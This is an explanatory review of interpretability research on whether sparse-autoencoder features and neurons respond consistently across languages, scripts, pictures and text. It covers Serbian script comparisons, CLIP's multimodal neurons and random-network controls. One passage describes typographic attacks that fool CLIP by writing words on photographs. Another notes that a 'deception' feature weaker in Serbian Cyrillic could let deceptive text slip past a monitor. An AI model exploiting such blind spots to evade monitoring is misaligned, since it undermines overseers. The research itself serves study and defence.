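Translating a passage or rewriting it in another script is the closest equivalent in text to viewing an object from a different angle. The monkeys in the toy experiment saw one object from four sides, and a neuron that represented the object should have responded to all four views. Similarly, a feature that represents what a sentence is about should fire on the sentence in English, in Russian and in any script. The comparison of number words with digits was a small test of this kind.

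### Where the analogy is loose

Translation can change meaning, whereas turning a toy leaves it the same object. The English word "bank" can mean a river bank or a place to keep money, and most languages use separate words for the two. Hussey, Christianson and colleagues (2017), in *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task*, excluded such words. Their 150 pairs of English and Spanish words had, as far as possible, one dominant sense and one direct translation, a standard that few ordinary sentences would meet.

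Grammar does not correspond exactly between languages either. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and that a noun's gender can differ even between related languages. Similarly, *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (Gallant Lab, 2026) reports that English and Chinese largely share representations of meaning in bilingual people's brains, but that each language alters the finer detail.

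A paraphrase avoids the differences between languages but changes the words, and therefore the tokens the model receives. Transliteration preserves the content best, because it replaces each letter with its counterpart in another script and keeps the wording the same. However, most languages have only one script in common use, so the model may have rarely seen text like the transliterated version. Serbian is an exception because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, so "airport" can be "aerodrom" or "аеродром".

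### Four versions of 300 sentences

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to separate the effects of script, language and wording. It took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and converted the Serbian to Latin script with a fixed letter-for-letter mapping. Each version of each sentence had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of about the same length, which made 3,600 texts in all.

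The language model Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, and corrected any that did not. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases and 91% of the Russian ones unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. They found a change of meaning in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases. Without this check, a feature that correctly responded to such a change would have looked unreliable.

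Karne ran every text through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token. At layer 31, about 22 of the 16,384 features were active on an average text. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two texts, their Jaccard overlap is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one, as in the Tversky score:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

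Suppose two texts each activate 22 features and share 16 of them. Together they activate 22 + 22 − 16 = 28 different features, so the overlap is 16/28, or 0.57. It would be 1 if the sets were identical and 0 if the sets shared no features.

The table gives the average overlap across all layers. The last column shows the equivalent number of shared features for two texts with 22 active features each.

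| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

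The difference between the bottom two rows is the best evidence that the features represent meaning. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have little in common except their content, yet they share far more features than unrelated sentences do, with an overlap of up to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

The comparison with unrelated sentences is essential because any two sentences share some features. For example, the features came from the last token, which in most sentences is a full stop. The figure for language comes from Serbian and Russian, which are closely related, so the overlap between Serbian and English might well be lower.

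Karne also found a similar pattern with a dictionary 16 times as wide, and in Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from a different group. The overlaps were lower (0.48 across scripts in Llama), but changing the script still had the smallest effect.

### Misses by single features

A researcher who relies on one feature needs to know whether that feature is reliable, rather than whether the set is. Karne therefore selected individual features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Karne also required their auto-interpretation labels on Neuronpedia to describe a topic or meaning, such as "airport", rather than a script or token type. A miss occurs when such a feature does not fire on another version of the same sentence.

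| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the deepest tested, the features missed more than a third of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences. A layer 40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features missed the Serbian Latin version instead. One labelled "diseases and conditions" missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin.

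The selection exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, because a feature chosen for firing on the English original will probably fire on an English paraphrase too, while nothing in the selection favoured Serbian. Karne therefore treats this gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither was used in the selection. Features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but about equally often at layer 16.

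Despite the rising miss rates, the deeper features are better overall at telling related from unrelated sentences. The selected features fired on 22–23% of unrelated sentences at layer 16, but on only 4–6% at layer 53. Informedness (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) rose slightly with depth for Serbian Cyrillic, from 0.56 to 0.62, and more for English paraphrases, from 0.64 to 0.87.

All these rates are based on activation at the last token. If an "airport" feature fires on "аеродром" in the middle of a sentence but is inactive at the end, that counts as a miss. Some misses may therefore occur because the model carries less information about a Serbian sentence forward to its end, rather than because the feature doesn't respond to the Serbian word. Recording the highest activation anywhere in the sentence would distinguish these cases.

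Smaller models had the same problem. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma-3-1B, features missed 6% of English paraphrases, 49% of Serbian Latin sentences and 58% of Serbian Cyrillic ones.

### Why sets overlap when single features fail

An overlap of 0.73 sounds high, but it already implies many misses. If two texts activate equally many features, the share of one text's features that are inactive on the other is

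$$\frac{1-J}{1+J}$$

For an overlap of 0.73 this is 0.27/1.73, or 16%, so on average about one feature in six drops out when the script changes. For an overlap of 0.39 it is 44%. The averages across layers understate the loss near the output, where the overlap between scripts falls sharply.

The misses may also be concentrated in the features that matter most to a researcher. Suppose 22 features are active on a Serbian sentence in one script. Of these, 14 respond to general properties, such as the end of a sentence, and fire in both scripts. The other 8 respond to the topic, and only 5 of those fire in the other script. The two versions then share 19 of the 25 features active in either one, an overlap of 0.76, even though 3 of the 8 topic features (38%) don't fire in the other script.

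This example shows a possible cause of Karne's results, but probably not the main one. When Karne dropped the requirement that the label describe a topic or meaning, the miss rates at layers 31 and 53 hardly changed. So at those layers, features with topic labels were about as reliable as the other features that had fired in both English and Russian.

Recordings from bilingual people show an even larger difference between single units and populations. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* describes hippocampal neurons in people who speak English and Spanish equally well. A few neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra", but most changed their preferences with the language. The distances between the population's responses to words were still similar in both languages, so words with similar responses in English also had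 similar responses in Spanish. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this remained true when the researchers excluded the few translation neurons. The study had only four participants.

A measure of such distances is less strict than Jaccard overlap. If every word activated one set of features in English and an entirely different set in Spanish, the overlap would be zero, but the distances between words could still match perfectly. A researcher could then read the meaning from the population in either language, but an auto-interpretation label written for an English feature would be useless for Spanish.

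### Evidence from other models and languages

Karne reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which compared only sets of features. The study used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and five Gemma models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The feature sets for the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. Here too, changing the script had less effect than paraphrasing. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

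These results agree with the later study's results for sets of features, but they could not have shown where individual features miss. The earlier study also assumed that Serbs use both scripts about equally often. The later one cites an estimate that about 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin script, which would help explain why Cyrillic fares worse.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict both studies. They transliterated languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin script and found that the overlap between the units for the romanised and original text was typically below 0.3. But they compared only units that respond mainly to one language, whereas Karne compared all active features. Units that distinguish Hindi from other languages may well rely on its script, even if the units for a sentence's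 topic do not. Romanised text may also be rare in training data, so the experiment may have changed the text's familiarity as well as its script.

Overlap between languages also varies greatly between models. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five small models the same school mathematics problems in six languages. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six, trained TopK SAEs with 128 active features, and measured the share of those 128 features that each pair of languages had in common.

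| Model | Features shared between languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

The ranges cover the layers tested. Llama's SAE features overlapped very little even on problems that it solved in all six languages, so a model can evidently give the right answer in each language while activating mostly different features.

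Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features function the same way in each language. While a model processed its solution in one language, they replaced the values of the shared features with those from another language and measured how much the prediction of the next token changed. In Gemma, values from a different problem changed the prediction about as much as values from the same problem in another language. About 90% of Gemma's features were shared whatever the problem was, so its high overlap is weak evidence that the features represent the particular problem.

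They then trained SAEs with an added objective that rewards similar feature activations for the same problem in every language. The activations became more similar at nearly every layer of all five models. Swapping a shared feature's value became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but more disruptive at all 16 layers tested in Gemma. Similar activations therefore do not guarantee that a feature has the same function in two languages.

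Brinkmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of shared features for grammar. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations for each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, in each language. They then estimated which SAE features most influenced each probe and compared the top 32 between languages. The overlap was as high as 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

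The ablation test removed the features that were in the top 32 for at least two languages. For Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore depended mainly on a small group of features that work across many languages.

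The ablation shows which features the probes use, but the model may use different ones when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed single features while the model translated sentences. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting the other concepts, but for some concepts changing one feature was not enough. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text.

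Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of this difference in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. In Gemma 2, they found 22 features that were often active when the model was about to translate, in all four language combinations they searched. Only one of the 22 consistently improved translations when they doubled its activation and worsened them when they removed it. In Gemma 3, they again found 22 such features, and one had a consistent effect. A feature that fires across languages may thus have little influence on the task, or other features may compensate when it changes.

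### Three explanations for a miss

A feature might miss a Serbian sentence because Serbian was rare in the training data, because a related feature fired instead, or because the label was wrong. More than one of these may apply to the same feature.

The order of the miss rates fits the first explanation. Karne cites figures for Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, in which about 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and under 0.3% in Serbian. But the comparison covers only four forms of text, and the selection of features also favoured English and Russian. The two Serbian scripts are also tokenised differently, averaging 45 tokens per sentence in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in set overlap, but did not report the same check for the misses of single features.

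Scarce training data could also affect the SAE but not the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained pairs of SAEs with the same design and amount of Wikipedia text, one on English only and the other on many languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAEs were better at steering the model into a chosen language while preserving the quality of its text. The improvement was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment did not measure misses, but a researcher could measure them with similar pairs. If the multilingual SAE had far fewer misses on the same model, the original SAE, rather than the model, would have caused the extra misses.

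Karne did not test whether related features fired instead, and lists this as a limitation. A feature for "sport" might replace one for "Olympic athletes" when the model has less information about the sentence. A more specific feature might also fire instead, as in the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a check for absorption. The check looks for cases in which a probe still detects the concept, the main feature is inactive, and another active feature points in nearly the same direction as the probe, as described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025).

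Karne's hand inspection of 60 misses is direct evidence that some labels are wrong, or at least incomplete. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating texts in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was present, even partly, in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence does not mention emergency preparedness, so this miss was not a failure to detect that concept.

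Multiplying the miss rates by 58% would not be a valid correction, because Karne did not check how often the concept was present in sentences where the features fired. A wrong label also cannot explain why the feature fired less often on Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script, because the label and the sentence are the same for both.

These explanations predict different results for a feature that misses a Serbian sentence:

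| Explanation | English texts written from the label | Probe for the labelled concept on the missed sentence | Other features on the missed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept poorly in Serbian | Activate the feature | Fails | No close substitute |
| The SAE represents Serbian poorly | Activate the feature | Succeeds | No close substitute, and a larger approximation error |
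| A related feature fires instead | Activate the feature | Succeeds | The same substitute in many sentences |
| The label is wrong | Often fail to activate it | Succeeds only if the sentence contains the concept | No particular pattern |

Native speakers should confirm that the missed sentence contains the concept before the researcher runs the probe. The researcher should train the probe on several languages and check it on other Serbian sentences, since a probe trained only on English might fail in Serbian even when the information is there. If a substitute appears, removing it should make the probe detect the concept less well.

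The first column resembles the clarity score in *FADE* (2025), a method for evaluating feature descriptions. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains, this score measures whether texts generated from a description activate the feature. Translating those texts would extend the test to other languages. If the English versions activate the feature and the Serbian Cyrillic ones do not, the label names the right concept but omits the limits of where it applies. Karne gives the example of someone who monitors a model with a feature labelled "deception". If the feature is weaker in Serbian Cyrillic, deceptive text in that script could pass unnoticed, and the person could not tell this from the label.

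Labels could include such limits if the language model that writes them were given examples in more than one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched text in 15 languages and wrote each label from a feature's 40 top-activating examples. This cost about $5 for 540 features, plus $45 to score the labels. If a feature is most active in English, its top 40 examples may all be in English despite the 15-language search. Taking the top few examples from each language would avoid this. The model could also describe where the feature fails if it were given translations that don't activate the feature.

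## Features that respond to both pictures and words

A translated sentence is still text, but a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge shares no letters or tokens with the bridge's name. A unit that responds to both must connect them through their meaning or because they often appear together. The best-known early examples in an artificial network come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

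### The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

CLIP has one half that processes pictures and another that processes captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons near the end of the picture half. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". The researchers compared this neuron to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. All the text in these experiments appeared inside images, and the picture half had learned to read it from the pixels.

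Goh and colleagues judged 76% of 50 sampled CLIP neurons interpretable and another 18% polysemantic. However, CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, adds that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

They studied a neuron for Donald Trump in more detail:

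1. They divided the neuron's range of activation into equal bands and sampled the same number of images from each, about 650 in all.
2. A person sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron.
3. They calculated the share of each category in each band.

More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Some weaker activations were for people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

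These shares measure precision at each level of activation. The researchers note that they are a poor measure of misses, because images the neuron misses are lost among the huge number with activations near zero. To look for misses, the researchers also searched the web for photographs of 11 named people giving speeches and compared the neuron's median response to each person. This test can reveal misses, but only for clear photographs of faces, not for drawings or names.

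### Typographic errors

CLIP's ability to read also causes mistakes. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's probability for "pizza" was 84% and its probability for "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. They repeated this with other words on 1,000 photographs and counted how often the top category changed to the intended one.

| Text on the photograph | Intended category | Pixels changed | Photographs that changed to it |
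|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers had searched for text that was effective at fooling the model, so these rates do not apply to words in general. OpenAI reports that handwritten labels on real objects can also fool the model.

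Dollar signs written on a picture of a dog can lead CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank, because they activate a finance neuron that also responds to piggy banks. Responding to both is useful for matching pictures with captions, since a caption may mention money in either case. But dollar signs written on a dog are very poor evidence that the dog is a piggy bank. The neuron's single activation value does not show whether it came from an object or from lettering. A classifier could use other neurons to tell the two apart, but CLIP's classifier often failed to do so.

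A unit can be invariant across pictures and words even when they are not equally good evidence for a particular conclusion. For example, a feature that fired on both a photograph of a gun and a sign saying "No guns" would correctly track the topic of guns, but someone who used it to detect actual guns would get false alarms from such signs.

The added text changed the activity of many neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't measure how much any single neuron contributed to the error.

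### Claude's features and a dictionary trained on text

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text, but Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on its activations for text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature still fired on pictures of the bridge. Their features for brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure also fired on relevant pictures.

Two features related to computer security responded more broadly. A feature for unsafe code fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures. A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. It also fired on advertisements for software that secretly records typing, but it may have responded to the words that advertisements usually contain.

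Testing a text-trained SAE on pictures is a stronger test than using an SAE trained on both forms. *Line of Sight* (2025), for example, trained SAEs on captioned images. Suppose a model represents pictures of bridges and text about bridges by two somewhat different directions. An SAE trained on both could use one feature instead of two by learning a direction between them. That feature would respond to both forms partly because of how the SAE was trained. Training on text alone does not reward this merging, so a response to the right pictures is evidence that the model itself represents them in a similar way to the text.

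The advantage applies only to positive results. If a feature from a text-trained SAE doesn't fire on a picture, the model may still be representing the concept in a direction that the SAE never learned. A text-trained SAE also can't show how many features are specific to pictures.

Templeton and colleagues found that some features fired strongly on many pictures regardless of content, so they excluded every feature that was active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge, followed by two features for San Francisco. This control is useful, but a single unrelated picture can't exclude features for bridges in general or for outdoor scenes.

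These six features are good evidence that some features generalise from text to pictures. They are not a random sample of the millions in the dictionaries, so we can't use them to estimate how common this is.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a similar test on an open model. They connected a picture-processing network to Gemma 2 2B through a linear adapter, which converts each picture into 256 vectors that the language model processes like tokens. They trained only the adapter, so existing SAEs trained on text still worked on the language model.

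For 1,000 pictures, the researchers excluded features that fired on more than 5% of pictures or more than 0.5% of the text data. They then asked GPT-4o whether the label of any of the three most active remaining features strongly matched something in the picture. They also measured how often labels matched when the model received the same information as text. The match between labels and pictures rose steeply in the middle layers and levelled off around layer 18 of 26.

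The same labels might also match many other pictures, especially if they name common things such as people or buildings. A researcher could measure this by asking GPT-4o to compare each set of labels with a randomly chosen picture.

### How many features respond to both

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) labelled features on a much larger scale. They trained SAEs on pictures and text in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts pictures. For each feature, they collected the parts of pictures and the words in captions that activated it most. Language models summarised the two sets separately and then judged whether the summaries had a consistent meaning.

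The table gives their results for an ordinary SAE. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Layer | Labelled features that respond to both | Share of these with consistent meanings | Share of all labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% |

Most features responded to both pictures and words, but only about a third of those had consistent meanings. One feature, from a modified SAE in the same study, responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". A count of features that respond to both pictures and words would include it, although it is evidently polysemantic.

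The modified SAE encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of a picture. Fewer features responded to both pictures and words, but the share of these with consistent meanings rose to 32–37%. Features with consistent meanings rose slightly to 24% of all labelled features at layer 5, but fell to 14–18% at the other layers.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) found far fewer shared features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They classed a feature as multimodal if its picture label and text label were similar. Of the first 5,000 features of an SAE, they classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal features made up 4.6% of those they could classify.

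That number depends heavily on the cutoff for similarity. Of the 249 features whose two labels they compared, 223 passed at a cutoff of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and only 23 at 0.9. The labels were also not independent, because the model that wrote them had access to the accompanying question and answer when labeling pictures, and to the pictures when labeling text. This could make two labels agree even if the feature responded to different things. As a partial check, Lanza and colleagues had a text-only model use the text labels to predict which sentences activated each feature. The labels scored about as well as those in text-only studies.

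The two studies used different models, data and definitions of agreement, so the gap between 20–25% and 4.6% does not show that Qwen shares more concepts between pictures and text than LLaVA does.

### Features that split by form

A third way to count shared features uses no labels. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four models, including CLIP, that turn a whole picture or caption into one vector. They gave each feature $i$ a modality score:

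$$M_i = \frac{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar z_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average activation on pictures or on text. The score is 1 for a feature that fires only on pictures, 0 for one that fires only on text, and 0.5 for one with equal average activation on both. Some features scored near 0.5, but almost all the activation came from features that scored near 0 or 1. The most active features stayed much the same when the researchers varied the ratio of pictures to text in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5, so an unbalanced training set does not explain the split.

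The score does not measure whether the meanings match. A feature that fired equally on pictures of pugs and the word "umpire" would score 0.5, while one that fired on bridges in both pictures and words, but ten times as strongly in pictures, would score 0.91.

The SAE can also exaggerate the split between pictures and text. Suppose a concept adds 2.0 to a feature's value in both pictures and text, but any picture adds another 0.1 and any text subtracts 0.1. If the SAE keeps only values above 2.0, the feature fires on the concept in pictures (2.1) but never in text (1.9). Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that fire almost entirely on pictures or almost entirely on text, even though their directions barely distinguish the two.

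The share of features that respond to both pictures and text depends partly on the SAE's design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used matching pursuit, which selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. The early steps accounted for what was specific to pictures or text, so later steps could select shared features. On the same four models, many more features scored near 0.5 than with standard SAEs.

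Researchers can also encourage feature sharing during training. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) adds a small reward for similar feature activations on a picture and its caption, and reports a check that the reward does not create shared concepts absent from the data. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) instead trains separate SAEs for pictures and text, then aligns their features. This made it easier to find the right caption for a picture without making the SAEs' approximation worse.

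In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reserve some features for pictures, some for text and some for both. They score an answer about a picture by the fraction of the shared features active in the answer that the picture also activates. Training three models to prefer higher-scoring answers made them describe fewer things that were not in the picture. This is good evidence that the shared features carry useful information about pictures, but the researchers set the number of shared features themselves, so it is not a finding about the model.

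### Controls for a test with pictures and text

A researcher who wants to test the Golden Gate Bridge feature should separate what a picture shows from any words in it:

| Input | Expected response if the feature tracks the bridge |
|---|---|
| The bridge, with no lettering in the picture | Fires |
| A similar red suspension bridge | Silent |
| San Francisco in fog, without the bridge | Silent |
| A dog, with "Golden Gate Bridge" written across the picture | Fires if it tracks the topic, silent if it tracks visible objects |
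| The same dog, with unrelated words of similar length | Silent |
| A passage about the bridge, with no picture | Fires |
| A passage about another landmark in the city | Silent |

Pictures and passages should go into the model separately. If a caption follows a picture in the same input, the model can carry information from the picture to the caption's tokens. A feature that responds only to pictures could then seem to respond to the caption.

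The cutoff for firing needs a separate check for pictures, because one picture can take up hundreds of tokens. If a feature fires by chance on 0.1% of picture tokens, independently for each token, it will fire at least once in about 23% of pictures with 256 tokens. Neighbouring parts of a picture are usually similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far higher than for a short sentence.

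The researcher should also choose the features before looking at their responses to pictures, because a search through a large dictionary would find some features that fire on a few pictures of the bridge by chance.

To estimate how common shared features are, the researcher could draw 1,000 features at random, label them from text alone and collect pictures that fit each label. Suppose 80 features respond reliably to the pictures that fit their labels, and 30 pass the same test with pictures chosen for other features. The best estimate is that about 50 features, or 5% of the sample, respond to the right pictures for a reason other than chance.

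## Selective units in untrained networks and retrained dictionaries

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard methods of the time identified voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. This analysis did not correct for the number of tests, and doing so removes the result.

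### A million tests

Suppose a researcher tests a million features for a response to one concept. 2,000 of them really respond to it, with P values close to zero, and any apparent response from the other 998,000 is due to chance.

| Rule for accepting a feature | Features accepted | False ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| P below 0.01, no correction | 11,980 | 9,980 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 2,105 | 105 |
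| Bonferroni at 5% | 2,000 | Usually none |

Without a correction, 83% of the accepted features are false. The Bonferroni correction, mentioned earlier for the Aniston neuron, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00000005. This keeps the chance of even one false result below 5%, but a test with shuffled labels would need about 20 million shuffles to reach that threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the P values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which the P value is at most $0.05k/1{,}000{,}000$. It accepts every feature up to that rank, so on average no more than 5% of the accepted features are false. In this example the threshold is about 0.0001, which needs only about 10,000 shuffles.

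Both corrections deal only with chance. A unit can also respond selectively, and do so reliably, in a network that has learned nothing.

### Selectivity from random connections

Many models of the visual cortex explain selectivity by structured wiring, in which neurons with similar preferences share more or stronger connections. But neuroscientists have found selective neurons where they could detect no such structure, for example in the olfactory cortex and in the visual cortex of mice that have just opened their eyes.

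Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, tested whether random connections alone can make neurons selective. They simulated a network of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The connections within the network and from its input layer were random. Each stimulus was a random pattern of firing in the input layer.

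Even so, the neurons were highly selective. On an index that, like $S$, runs from 0 to 1, the excitatory neurons averaged 0.68 and the inhibitory ones 0.56. The IT neurons in Zoccolan and colleagues' study averaged 0.40, but the values can't be compared directly because the stimuli were different.

Random wiring would normally average out selectivity. If a neuron summed 1,000 inputs with the firing rates used in this simulation, the total would vary between stimuli by only about 5% of its mean. In the simulated network, strong inhibition cancels most of the constant part of the input, so the variation is about as large as the constant part that remains. The neuron's firing threshold then cuts off the weaker responses, making the neuron even more selective.

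Excitatory neurons with similar preferences were slightly more likely to be connected, because a neuron's random connections help determine what it prefers. With a realistic number of connections, the difference is only a few percent. Someone who examined the wiring afterwards might have taken this pattern as a sign that the wiring had a purpose.

High selectivity is therefore not evidence of learning or design. But the input neurons in this simulation were already selective, so the network preserved selectivity rather than creating it. The stimuli also had no content that could take different forms, so the simulation could not test whether a neuron responds to both a person's face and her name. For that reason, the result undermines lifetime sparseness as evidence of learning much more than it undermines the tests for concept cells.

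### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and in others they randomised these too. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so it received no consistent information about the text.

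A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages had activated the feature. In the largest model, the areas under the ROC curve for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The SAEs also approximated the activations of trained and random models about equally well. In the smaller models, the labels scored noticeably worse for the random versions.

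Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed clearly in how many different tokens activate a feature. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models, because most of their features responded to one token or a few. However, high entropy does not prove that a feature represents an abstract concept, since the control with random vectors had high entropy throughout.

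*SAEBench* later compared a trained Pythia-1B with a randomly initialised one and found larger differences:

| Measure | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Label scores, Heap and colleagues | Similar to random in the largest model |
| Accuracy of the SAE's approximation, Heap and colleagues | Similar to random |
| Token entropy, Heap and colleagues | Higher than random, especially in later layers |
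| *SAEBench* scores apart from targeted probe perturbation | Generally much higher than random |
| Targeted probe perturbation, *SAEBench* | Not higher than random |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one class of text and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse. The probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose. *SAEBench* therefore warns against comparing this score between models and says most of its other scores are also meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

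The *SAEBench* scores include one for automatic labels, so the two studies partly disagree. The difference in model size may explain some of the disagreement, because Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. The tasks also differ, because the judge in *SAEBench* predicts which whole passages activate a feature, not which tokens.

### What a random network preserves

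A defender of SAEs can reply that a random network still preserves real structure in its input. Suppose the input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of $z$ active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. A feature that fires on the word "bridge" in a random network can therefore be a good detector of that word.

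The control supports this reply. When the same token had a different vector each time, the label scores fell to near chance, so the high scores for random networks probably depended on token identity. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of networks trained on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a random network is less likely to carry over a ready-made pattern for it from the input.

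Preserved structure may be only part of the explanation. In simulations with unstructured random inputs, Heap and colleagues found that an SAE could approximate a small random network's outputs with few features more easily than it could the inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

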